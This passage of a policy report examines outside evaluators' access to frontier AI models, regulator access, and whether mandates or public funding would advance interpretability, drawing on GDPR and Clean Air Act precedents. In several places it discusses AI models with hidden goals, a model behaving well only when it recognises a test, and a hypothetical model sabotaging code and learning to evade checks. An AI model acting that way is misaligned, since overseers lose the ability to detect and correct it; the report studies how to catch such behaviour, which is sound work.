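So at least one embedded organisation has an agreement that includes looking inside a developer's models. But thezvi observes that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined its "deep access". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The table compares the main arrangements.

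| Evaluator | Access described | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk-assessment teams have, apart from the exclusions above | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
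| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected alignment evaluations | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo could probably examine activations if OpenAI let it load the saved versions of a model, but the description doesn't specify this. METR will also work at OpenAI, on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. It can sample from saved versions of the model and study transcripts and monitoring records, but it could do all of this without seeing the model's activations.

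Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can request more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the evaluator's right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. These rights matter for interpretability because a finding of no hidden goal is much weaker evidence if the developer refused to provide activations.

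Critics also worry about assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An interpretability researcher with a worrying result might therefore have trouble telling the assessors. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them.

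OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). The promise is useful, but Apollo would find it hard to check, because almost any finding about a model's internals contains some intellectual property that OpenAI could cite as its reason for withholding it.

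Time can limit an examination as much as access does. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Mother Jones reports that the investigators considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### When only the regulator sees the evidence

Governments could require access instead of relying on companies to offer it, as the European Commission still did in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not reached that stage. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such models secure, its spokesperson gave no specifics. A developer could reasonably want those specifics before giving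 officials access to a model's internals.

On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. In early November this was still only a proposal. When access is voluntary, a company can choose to proceed without granting it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, days before it pledged to embed evaluators.

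Giving the evidence only to a regulator protects secrets and may make companies more candid, since they have less reason to avoid a worrying experiment if the result won't be made public. But outsiders then can't tell whether officials understood the evidence or ignored it. China's registry already has this problem, since the public can read a company's short summary but not its self-assessment.

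When a review stays private, other experts also lose the chance to correct mistakes. After reviewing the research-and-development section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of model use for its sample size and framing, among other things. Readers of the published review learned that informed people disagreed, and roughly why. If METR had sent its objections only to an official, the public would have seen only Anthropic's conclusion.

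Interpretability evidence especially needs this kind of scrutiny. A regulator shown neatly labelled features might not think to ask how a random network would score. Outside researchers who knew the developer's method could raise that question without seeing the weights or features.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is fairly open, but it still keeps some findings from the public. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that such a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it could tell the committee but not the public. A law could keep the technical evidence confidential while guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish their overall conclusion about internal models and to state which evidence the developer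 refused to show them.

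## Would a requirement pull research toward safety?

Giving evaluators access helps them judge the models that developers have already built. Supporters of a requirement also hope that it would improve the methods. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that explainability requirements could lead laboratories to invest more in interpretability, and Amodei presented disclosure in 2025 as a way for governments to encourage the research. For a rule to have that effect, four things have to happen in turn:

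1. The rule creates demand. Developers have to file evidence about their models' internals, so they need some. This fails if a developer can comply by reporting that it has none.
2. Developers hire interpretability researchers or buy tools and audits. But they might just ask their current staff to write up work they were doing anyway.
3. Researchers follow the jobs and the problems. If experienced people are scarce, though, developers may only hire them away from universities and nonprofits, and the field won't grow.
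4. Understanding relevant to safety improves. It won't if the work that sells best is work that fills in the form.

Research counts as relevant to safety here if it helps find a model's hidden goals, predict a failure or check that a fix worked. Suppose a developer catches its model sabotaging code and trains it to stop. A useful method would help the developer tell whether the model has lost the tendency or has only learned to recognise when someone is checking. A readable account of how the model processes code could satisfy a filing requirement without showing which of these happened.

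### What grew after Europe's data-protection law

The closest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions about people. Lawyers disagree about how much explanation it requires. According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), the article on automated decisions guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation. On a strict reading, people have a right only to learn how the system works in general.

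Research on explainable AI boomed in the same years, and some researchers credit the GDPR. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the law contributed to exponential growth in explanation methods, but doesn't test the claim. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) analysed the words in titles, abstracts and keywords and found a shift towards "explainable AI" around 2018. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also found a marked increase in papers in 2018, though the number it counted had been rising steadily since 2016 and didn't grow exponentially overall.

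DARPA, which funds research for the US military, could explain the growth in explainable AI research at least as well as the GDPR. It set up a programme on explainable AI because deep learning systems were becoming powerful but opaque. Accounts of when the programme began range from 2015 to 2017. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), from a laboratory at CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, analysed more than 16,000 publications. It found that terms like "explainable AI" took off from 2016, largely coinciding with DARPA's programme. In 2017, influential papers began citing the GDPR as a major motive.

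European governments were also paying for the research. EU grants, including one for a project called "XAI", supported *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR. The law, the grants and the spread of deep learning all arrived within a few years of each other, so annual publication counts can't separate their effects. *MAIR* (2021) introduced software for tracing links between policy documents and 742 papers on explainability because "we know little about the dynamics and structure of this impact".

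CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, put explainable AI at the centre of its 2020–2024 plan and gives European regulation as one of its reasons. It names both the GDPR and the AI Act, but only the GDPR was in force when the plan began, and the European Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021. CRIL's other reason was that people using AI in sensitive settings need a way to reject wrong predictions, and they would need this even without a law.

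The methods that became popular mostly explain single decisions. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers published through 2022. The two papers that computer scientists in the field cited most introduced LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The next most cited papers were on saliency maps and a related method for images. None of these four methods is designed to find a goal that a model conceals. All four appeared before the GDPR took effect, so the law may have increased their use without causing anyone to invent them.

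Jacovi found that XAI spread fastest outside computer science in 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR; in 2018, when the GDPR began to apply; and in 2021, when the EU proposed the AI Act. The timing suggests a connection, but Jacovi doesn't test for one. Papers also take time to write and publish, so a response to a law within the same year would be surprising.

Although XAI research has grown, Berkouk and colleagues report that researchers haven't agreed on any technique and that critics have shown many to be fragile or easy to manipulate. The share of literature reviews is at least five times as large among XAI papers as among papers on comparable topics. The team takes this as a sign that researchers are still trying to organise the field. Findings about the methods' basic limits have had little effect on what researchers do, and new methods keep appearing.

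The CNIL study also found that nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI researchers had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Only 10 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers appeared in the XAI database. Berkouk and colleagues suggest that XAI works as a "shield", absorbing outside criticism while the people who build the leading systems continue their work. They present this as a hypothesis and don't think anyone planned it.

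Interpretability research on frontier models starts from a better position because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have interpretability teams working alongside the people who build the models. But the GDPR years suggest that outside demand can lead to thousands of papers without much progress on the question a safety regulator would ask. European law called for explanations that an affected person could use, and researchers produced many of them.

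### How the catalytic converter happened

The 1970 US Clean Air Act is a more encouraging precedent. It is the standard example of a technology-forcing rule, one that demands something current technology can't yet do in order to bring it about. According to Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, carmakers had to cut three pollutants by 90%, two of them within five years. They fought the deadlines and won several delays:

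| Pollutant | Original deadline for a 90% cut | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | Delayed to 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | Delayed to 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976, at 0.4 grams per mile | Delayed to 1981 and loosened to 1.0 grams per mile |

The law set a limit and a test but didn't tell carmakers which device to use. In *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, Johnson (2016) considers this freedom important to the law's success. Honda met the interim standard for 1975 with a redesigned engine, while other companies fitted catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones.

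Carmakers could build on a catalytic converter that the engineer Eugène Houdry had already invented. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) explains that Houdry's device couldn't work with leaded petrol and that nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold. Carmakers couldn't solve the lead problem alone because they didn't sell the petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved it by ordering petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel from January 1975.

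Five manufacturers asked the EPA for more time to meet the standards, which the administrator could suspend for one year. In 1973 the EPA set looser interim standards for 1975 (*Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). The industry still objected. *Time* reported that General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II would look for ways to soften both the interim and the final standards. By March 1975, the agency was about to decide on another suspension, of the 1977 standards, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975).

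The delays had one useful side effect. To decide whether carmakers really couldn't comply, the EPA had to find out what the technology could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings the agency conducted between 1972 and 1975, which produced information for regulators, suppliers and consumer advocates as well as carmakers.

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, had warned that the 90% requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". A California Air Resources Board report found that almost all carmakers fitted a first generation of catalysts in 1975 and a more advanced one between 1979 and 1981. The EPA estimated that a 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. According to Johnson, the limit for nitrogen oxides fell by about 98% between 1975 and 2005.

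To test whether the law caused the innovation, Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The annual count rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 until the late 1980s, when it began to rise again. They measured the law's strictness by the cost of compliance and found a clear link between strictness and patenting in 1970–1973 and 1990–1993, when Congress had just demanded large cuts. After Congress postponed the deadlines in 1977, the link was slightly negative.

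This is much better evidence than anyone has for the GDPR, because patenting rose and fell with the pressure, though patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. Carmakers may also have largely worked out the advanced converter by the mid-1970s, in which case patenting would have fallen even without a delay. Lee and colleagues don't know whether companies cut other research to fund this work.

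The Act was less successful in meeting its broader goal of clean air across the country by 1977. Downing and Brady note that most urban areas still violated federal air-quality standards that summer. They blame, among others, Congress for an "unenforceable and unrealistic law" and the EPA for weak enforcement. The rule led to the device, but dirty cars and other sources of pollution remained for years.

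### Would the same conditions hold for interpretability?

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emissions standards with a 1969 airbag mandate and argues that how regulators carry out such a policy strongly affects the technology that follows. So the emissions standards don't show that requiring what is not yet possible generally works. The table compares the conditions that helped the catalytic converter with the position of interpretability.

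| Condition | Catalytic converter | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable target | Grams of each pollutant per mile, in a standard test | Detection rates for planted flaws, but no measure for goals that arise naturally |
| A known route | A working device with known faults | Several candidate methods, none of them reliable |
| Credible enforcement | The standards applied to every new car sold | Fines under US state laws for breaking disclosure duties, none for failing to look inside a model |
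| An obstacle the regulator could remove | Leaded petrol | Outsiders' lack of access to frontier models' activations |

A measurable target is the hardest condition to meet. A tailpipe test measures the pollutant itself, while a test with planted flaws measures a stand-in for the hidden goals regulators care about. Volkswagen later cheated even on the direct measurement, with software that turned on full emission controls only when a car was being tested. A target for finding planted flaws would probably make researchers better at finding them, but not necessarily at finding flaws that arise naturally.

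The technical path is also less clear for interpretability. By 1973, according to Time, engineers had placed nearly all their hopes in the catalytic converter and had specific problems left to solve, such as lead and heat. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent list, and Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders shows how quickly a leading method can lose favour. If Congress required a reliable "MRI for AI" by 2029, developers would have to discover a method rather than fix an existing one.

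Enforcement depends on political will more than on science. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, credits early enforcement with cementing the Act's importance. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a provision that let a state shut down a polluting plant even if no feasible technology yet existed to meet the limit. A law that let a regulator block the release of a model would put similar pressure on developers, but they would have less reason to invest if they expected the government to back down, as patenting after the 1977 delay suggests.

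Johnson adds that rules had to be predictable, because companies found uncertainty worse than regulation, and some demanded that the government settle the rules. This counts against a duty that begins only when some method passes a validation test, since no developer could tell whether that would take one year or ten. A published schedule would be easier to plan for, but the government might have to postpone it.

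Access is the one condition on which interpretability could match the catalytic converter fairly soon. Carmakers couldn't remove lead from petrol by themselves, so the EPA helped. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phasedown of lead to 1974, when the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters, so regulators dealt with the obstacle before the first deadline. An AI regulator could similarly help outside researchers by requiring developers to let them run experiments on frontier models' activations without releasing the weights.

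### Could a mandate slow the research down?

Opponents can predict the opposite. Developers would keep using whichever tools had satisfied the regulator, researchers would spend their time on filings, and only the largest companies could afford to comply.

A law that names a specific method could stall the development of better tools. Lee and colleagues explain that companies have little incentive to improve on a mandated technology. A performance standard reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because regulators often base the required result on a prototype, and the standard then favours that prototype in practice. For example, a test built from flaws that today's probes can detect would encourage more work on probes, even if a different method were better at finding subtler flaws.

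The effect on researchers' time depends on how many new people a rule attracts. If compliance takes up a share *d* of everyone's working time, the field has to grow by the following amount just to do as much other research as before:

required growth = 1/(1 − *d*) − 1

If compliance takes 20% of researchers' time, the field must grow by 25% to keep the same amount of time for other research. If it takes 40%, the field must grow by 67%. These shares are invented, and the calculation treats a newcomer as equal to an experienced researcher, so the real requirement would be higher for some years. Safety documents can take a lot of work. Anthropic's pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4 took six months. Some compliance work is also research, such as measuring how often a method finds planted flaws, but rewriting the same description for three state governments is not.

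Large companies would probably find a mandate easier to bear. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. Lee and colleagues found that carmakers with a larger share of the American market tended to patent more. The revenue threshold in US state laws limits the problem, but a company just above it would still pay a larger share of its revenue than OpenAI.

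Smaller companies could gain as suppliers. Emission rules created a market for firms that didn't make cars, such as Engelhard and Corning, and Lee and colleagues found that both suppliers and carmakers responded to the strict periods. Amodei thinks much of interpretability suits academics and independent researchers because many parts of it don't require huge amounts of computing. In 2025 Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups. Start-ups need customers with a reason to buy, so a requirement might matter more to these firms than to Anthropic's own team.

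Supporters of disclosure, including Amodei, reply that it could spread good practice between competing laboratories with less risk of these problems. Something similar has already happened without a legal requirement. About two months after Anthropic published its experiment on suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google DeepMind's team used the experiment as its main example of the research it wanted to do.

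That episode supports the idea that published methods spread, but it is weaker evidence for a law because Anthropic published voluntarily. A disclosure rule would add the most where a developer would rather not share useful findings or admit that it does no interpretability work. Researchers could also learn from the disclosures which methods developers rely on and where those methods fail, and choose problems accordingly. These benefits would be lost if the rule let developers describe their work in general terms.

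### What researchers and developers did in 2025 and 2026

European explainability research has recently engaged more with the law. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel and Stenberg (2025) examined a real clinical decision-support system with a team of AI Act specialists and engineers. They see regulation pulling the field towards real-world use, but observe that most researchers still focus more on technical measures than on compliance. This may be partly because the AI Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements, so researchers can't easily tell what would satisfy it.

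Some researchers have begun to fill that gap themselves. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes a score for how well an explanation method meets a particular legal duty. It rates each method on properties such as faithfulness and robustness, then weights each property by whether the law makes it mandatory, partial or optional. This is direct evidence that a law can change what researchers work on. It also shows how the last of the four steps could go wrong, because a method could improve its legal score without getting better at revealing a dangerous tendency. A safety regulator would also want faithfulness, however.

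*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), published five years after the GDPR took effect, found widespread confusion about AI standards and rules in interviews with people in industry. It found only a few examples of explainable AI contributing to trustworthy systems, and concluded that much research remained before explainable AI could help with certification.

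Frontier developers have shown some demand for interpretability, but for several different reasons. Amodei hoped it would bring a commercial advantage mainly in industries that value explanations of decisions, a market that probably does little to reward finding hidden goals. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs is much closer to safety, but it followed a summer of serious incidents and a public promise by Sam Altman, not a law requiring interpretability.

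None of this evidence measures whether a legal requirement increased interpretability research on frontier models, and no US state has imposed one whose effects could be studied. Any claim that a mandate would pull research toward safety therefore rests on inference from older rules in other fields. The emissions case suggests that a strict, measurable and credible demand can produce new technology when engineers already have a promising route. Experience with the GDPR suggests that a vague demand for explanations will mostly produce explanations. This favours asking developers how often their interpretability methods find planted flaws over asking them to explain their models, though it might improve research only on planted flaws.

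## Would public funding do more than a mandate?

Public funding would probably do more than a mandate to improve basic interpretability methods, but it would give developers little new reason to use them. A mandate influences research indirectly, by giving developers a reason to want the results. A government can also fund research directly, and can start before anyone knows what a mandate should require.

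### Why companies might spend too little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable way to detect hidden goals would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of five frontier developers. The method would be worth developing, because the five would gain $50 million in total. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, while its competitors could read the paper and gain $10 million each for free. Each developer would therefore rather wait for someone else to pay. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good, and subsidy is a standard remedy for underinvestment in it.

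The $50 million also leaves out the public's stake. If a model with a hidden goal caused a catastrophe, much of the harm would fall on people who were never the developer's customers. Even five developers acting together would therefore tend to spend too little.

The case for public funding is weaker for methods that improve a product. Goodfire's probes reduced hallucinations cheaply, and companies will pay for work like that without a grant. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish a lot of interpretability research that their competitors can use. The case is strongest for work that no customer asks for, such as measuring how often a method misses planted flaws or checking whether it gives the same results on a random network.

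*AI Forge* (2026), from the US military's research agency DARPA, argues for public spending on different grounds. It claims that private industry neglects problems specific to national security because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. The obstacle here is a lack of customers, not the risk that competitors will copy a result. This argument favours research that military users need, which may not be what a safety regulator needs.

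Developers may ignore publicly funded interpretability research. A company that wants to release a model next month has little to gain from a new scan that could only delay the release. Catalytic converters existed before the 1970 Clean Air Act, but carmakers didn't fit them widely until they faced the act's emissions deadlines. University researchers also work mostly on open models, so a developer can doubt that their methods would work on its own models.

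### The Federation of American Scientists' plan

In a June 2025 policy memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, argues for public funding mainly as a way to increase AI adoption. It argues that officials won't trust AI in military operations or other high-stakes work if nobody can explain it. The Federation shares Amodei's worry that human-level systems could arrive before reliable interpretability does. It expects that without faster research, the government will have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind.

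The memo describes three nearer-term uses: correcting a model's outdated facts, removing memorised secrets, and blocking jailbreaks. Existing techniques for the first two can damage the model's performance, and the Federation hopes that a better understanding of how models store knowledge would reduce the damage. None of these uses involves finding a hidden goal, although the memo lists scheming among the ways a system could fail. Research on these uses could make models more dependable for government users without giving a regulator much information about the models' goals.

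The Federation's first recommendation is for the government to invest in basic interpretability research, with money that would arrive in four steps:

1. The National Science and Technology Council names interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research for the next three to five years.
2. The White House budget office tells agencies to align their budgets with the plan.
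3. DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies ask Congress for money.
4. Congress appropriates it, and the agencies spend it.

Naming a priority commits nobody to an amount, and Congress can refuse at the last step. If the money does arrive, the Federation wants agencies to use more than ordinary grants. They could offer prizes, give tax credits to companies that do interpretability research or adopt interpretable AI, or act as the first buyer of a new interpretability platform. They could also make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if somebody manages to develop it. For example, an agency might promise to pay $200,000 each for 100 audits by the first method to pass a stated test. The $20 million would reward the method's inventor and also ensure that somebody used it. (This example is invented, since the Federation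 doesn't work out how any of these mechanisms would apply to interpretability.)

Its second recommendation is research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations. Government experts would attack a model to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and interpretability researchers would then try to find the cause and fix it. The agreements would combine the government's knowledge of threats, the company's model and the researchers' tools. They would also give researchers concrete failures to explain, the task for which current methods have been most useful.

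The third is that agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. An agency could count a system's opacity as a cost when it compares bids. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $10.8 million. If the agency adds $1 million to the first bid for the risk of hidden weaknesses, the second bid wins. The agency would find it difficult to justify the $1 million to the losing company.

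The Federation acknowledges that this preference requires a ranking of systems, which is hard to produce today. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could start developing standard measures of interpretability, but says this may be premature. It also thinks that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability could help the government see which ones are doing enough, though perhaps without providing enough information to rank them. Part of the funding plan therefore has the same problem as a mandate, because nobody can yet measure what the government would be paying for. Grants and research agreements can start without a ranking, but tax credits at least need a definition of interpretability research, or companies will claim them for ordinary debugging.

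The memo gives no dollar figure for any of the three recommendations, which makes it impossible to compare their cost with their likely benefit.

### What governments have funded

The Trump administration took up part of the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", as quoted by Breaking Defense, and calls this a problem for defence and other uses where lives are at stake. It calls for DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to IAPS, a think tank, the plan also supports including these subjects in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, much as the Federation had asked. The sentence calling for the DARPA programme sets no budget.

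DARPA and NSF built the AI Forge programme around short projects led by universities. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on which problems to work on. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from 1 June, describes several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to the request.

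The first round was smaller than the top of that range. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, lists a cap of $1.5 million per project, with computing costs counted separately. Ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million, split among interpretability and the programme's other subjects. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Its front page later listed a second set of research challenges but no awards.

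Some of the research that AI Forge calls interpretability doesn't examine a model's internals. The June report set five challenges under that heading:

- **Causes:** find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress.
- **Long failures:** trace a failure that develops over many steps, without access to the model's internals.
- **Automation:** generate explanations at scale and keep verifying them, so that fluent but false ones don't mislead people.
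- **Agents:** explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, including its plans, memory and use of tools.
- **Scientific results:** check the work of AI systems that know more than human experts.

The second round has only two interpretability challenges, on predicting failures and establishing their causes. The challenge on causes is close to what a safety regulator needs, while the challenge on long failures is explicitly black-box. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the checking of scientific results under a new heading, "AI Assurance". A figure for AI Forge's "interpretability" spending in the first round could therefore include much other work.

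The programme's terms partly suit the economic argument for subsidy, because universities should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would let any developer use them. The grants can also pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, which would help a small field grow. But 12 months is short for basic research, and it isn't clear how much access researchers will have to a model's internals. DARPA promises access to frontier-scale computing and models, and applicants ask for computing or model credits, but neither provision mentions activations.

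NSF had already funded shared equipment for this purpose, giving $9 million in May 2024 to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern (Northeastern University, 2024). Most university groups cannot afford the computing power to run very large models, so the Fabric hosts open models and lets researchers read and change their internals remotely. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models of up to 405 billion parameters. A researcher could suppress a direction in one of them much as Anthropic did in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

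The Fabric can't do this for Claude because it hosts only open models. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) argues that the American AI industry is behind foreign competitors because it blocks the access that interpretability requires. If this is right, more public computing wouldn't remove the main obstacle, and a rule giving outside researchers access might do more than another $9 million.

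CAISI's own work has mostly been testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release and "targeted research". By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with weakened safeguards. These agreements resemble the Federation's second recommendation, but the announcement doesn't mention interpretability. NIST also relaunched its AI consortium, which has about 280 members, with six working groups. None of the subjects that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists for them is interpretability. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

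Britain moved faster: its AI Security Institute launched a research fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By 20 February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund, so competitors can sometimes share the cost of research that benefits them all, at least when a government organises it.

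Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists interpretability among the fund's subjects, but the Institute's announcement doesn't give the amount that went to it. The announcement describes three projects at length, which involve designing a system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily, applying economics to the control of AI, and trying to make training more predictable. None of them is mainly about reading a trained model's activations.

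In February the AI Security Institute expected to take applications for another funding round that summer. By August its *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the Institute still planned other academic grants. A university would find it hard to hire a research group with funding this uncertain.

| Programme | Amount | Date | Share for interpretability |
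|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NSF) | $9 million | May 2024 | All of it supports the study of model internals |
| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round; no total announced | Began in 2026 | One of three subjects in the first round; no amount given |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million, including company money | July 2025 to February 2026 | Not given |

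Private spending is hard to compare with these sums. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) puts American companies' investment in AI at an estimated $109.1 billion in 2024, but that figure covers all AI and doesn't separate out items as small as the pay and computing for Anthropic's interpretability team. Schmidt Sciences and other private donors contributed to the British fund, but the announcement gives an individual amount only for OpenAI. These figures show that identifiable public funding is modest, but not whether companies underinvest in interpretability, which depends on how much they already spend on it.

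### What each policy can buy

The table compares six forms that funding or regulation could take, each with different weaknesses. The times are rough judgements and assume that the government has already found the money or passed the law.

| Policy | What it pays for | Who picks the problems | How soon it could act | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Researchers' time, whether or not they succeed | Funders and the experts who advise them | First awards in months, useful methods in years | Papers that no developer uses |
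| Prizes | A result, after somebody achieves it | Whoever writes the winning test | Years, and perhaps never | Methods that win the test and work nowhere else |
| Shared computing | Experiments on large models | Researchers, within the models on offer | Months once the system runs | No access to the models that matter most |
| Procurement preference | Interpretable systems that agencies buy | The purchasing agency | The next large contract | Sellers optimise a poor ranking |
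| Disclosure duty | Nothing directly; developers pay to report | The legislature decides what developers report | Months | Vague statements, or reports that nobody reads |
| Result standard | Nothing directly; developers pay to comply | The regulator sets the target | Years, if no method can yet meet it | Blocked releases or a weakened standard |

Public funding isn't clearly faster than a mandate. California's disclosure law was enacted in September 2025 and took effect the following January, while AI Forge still had no active projects in August. But the British fund chose 60 projects within seven months of its launch, so some of the American delay comes from how the government designed the programme.

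A prize lets the government pay only for success and lets outsiders try methods that an expert panel would have rejected. However, a laboratory with a 10% chance of winning a $10 million prize can expect only $1 million on average, and it has to pay for the work in advance. Large companies can afford that more easily than universities. A prize also requires a test of success, and there isn't one for hidden goals that arise naturally. A prize for finding planted flaws would have the same weakness as a legal standard based on them, although the risk would be wasted money rather than a wrongly approved model.

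Procurement is the only kind of funding in the table that directly rewards a developer for using interpretability on a product. Its effect depends on how much the developer wants the contract. An agency could ask each bidder how often its methods found flaws that an outside laboratory had planted in the model, which would avoid having to rank whole systems. Bidders would probably tailor their methods to that test eventually, but the test is harder to satisfy than a request for an "interpretable" model.

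### Paying for the test before setting the standard

A staged law could require developers to detect planted flaws once an independent laboratory had shown that some method works. Developers have little reason to pay for that demonstration, since its success would impose a new duty on them, so funding it would be a particularly good use of public money.

The cost depends on how many models the laboratory needs. The 90% catch rate takes 29 catches in a row, as calculated earlier. To show with the same 95% confidence that the method wrongly flags no more than 5% of models without planted flaws, the laboratory also needs 59 such models and no false alarms:

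0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

That makes 88 models, or 176 if the law requires the demonstration on models from two developers. If preparing and checking each one cost $50,000, the total would be $8.8 million for 88 models, about the size of NSF's grant for the Fabric. The $50,000 is a guess, and the real figure for a frontier model could be far higher. Any error in the method's results, or too much similarity between the models, would raise the number needed.

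A public laboratory can plant flaws in an open model by itself, but it needs the developer's cooperation to plant them in a proprietary one. A legislature could pair public funding with a requirement that developers let the laboratory train flawed copies on their servers, where the weights would stay. The laboratory could keep its newest flawed models secret and publish older ones, so that universities had realistic models to practise on.

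Disclosure would also help a funder choose projects. If developers had to report which methods they used and which planted flaws those methods missed, an agency could direct grants to the worst gaps. AI Forge now relies on companies to describe their problems in a workshop, and they may mainly mention problems they want others to solve.

### Could the money do more elsewhere?

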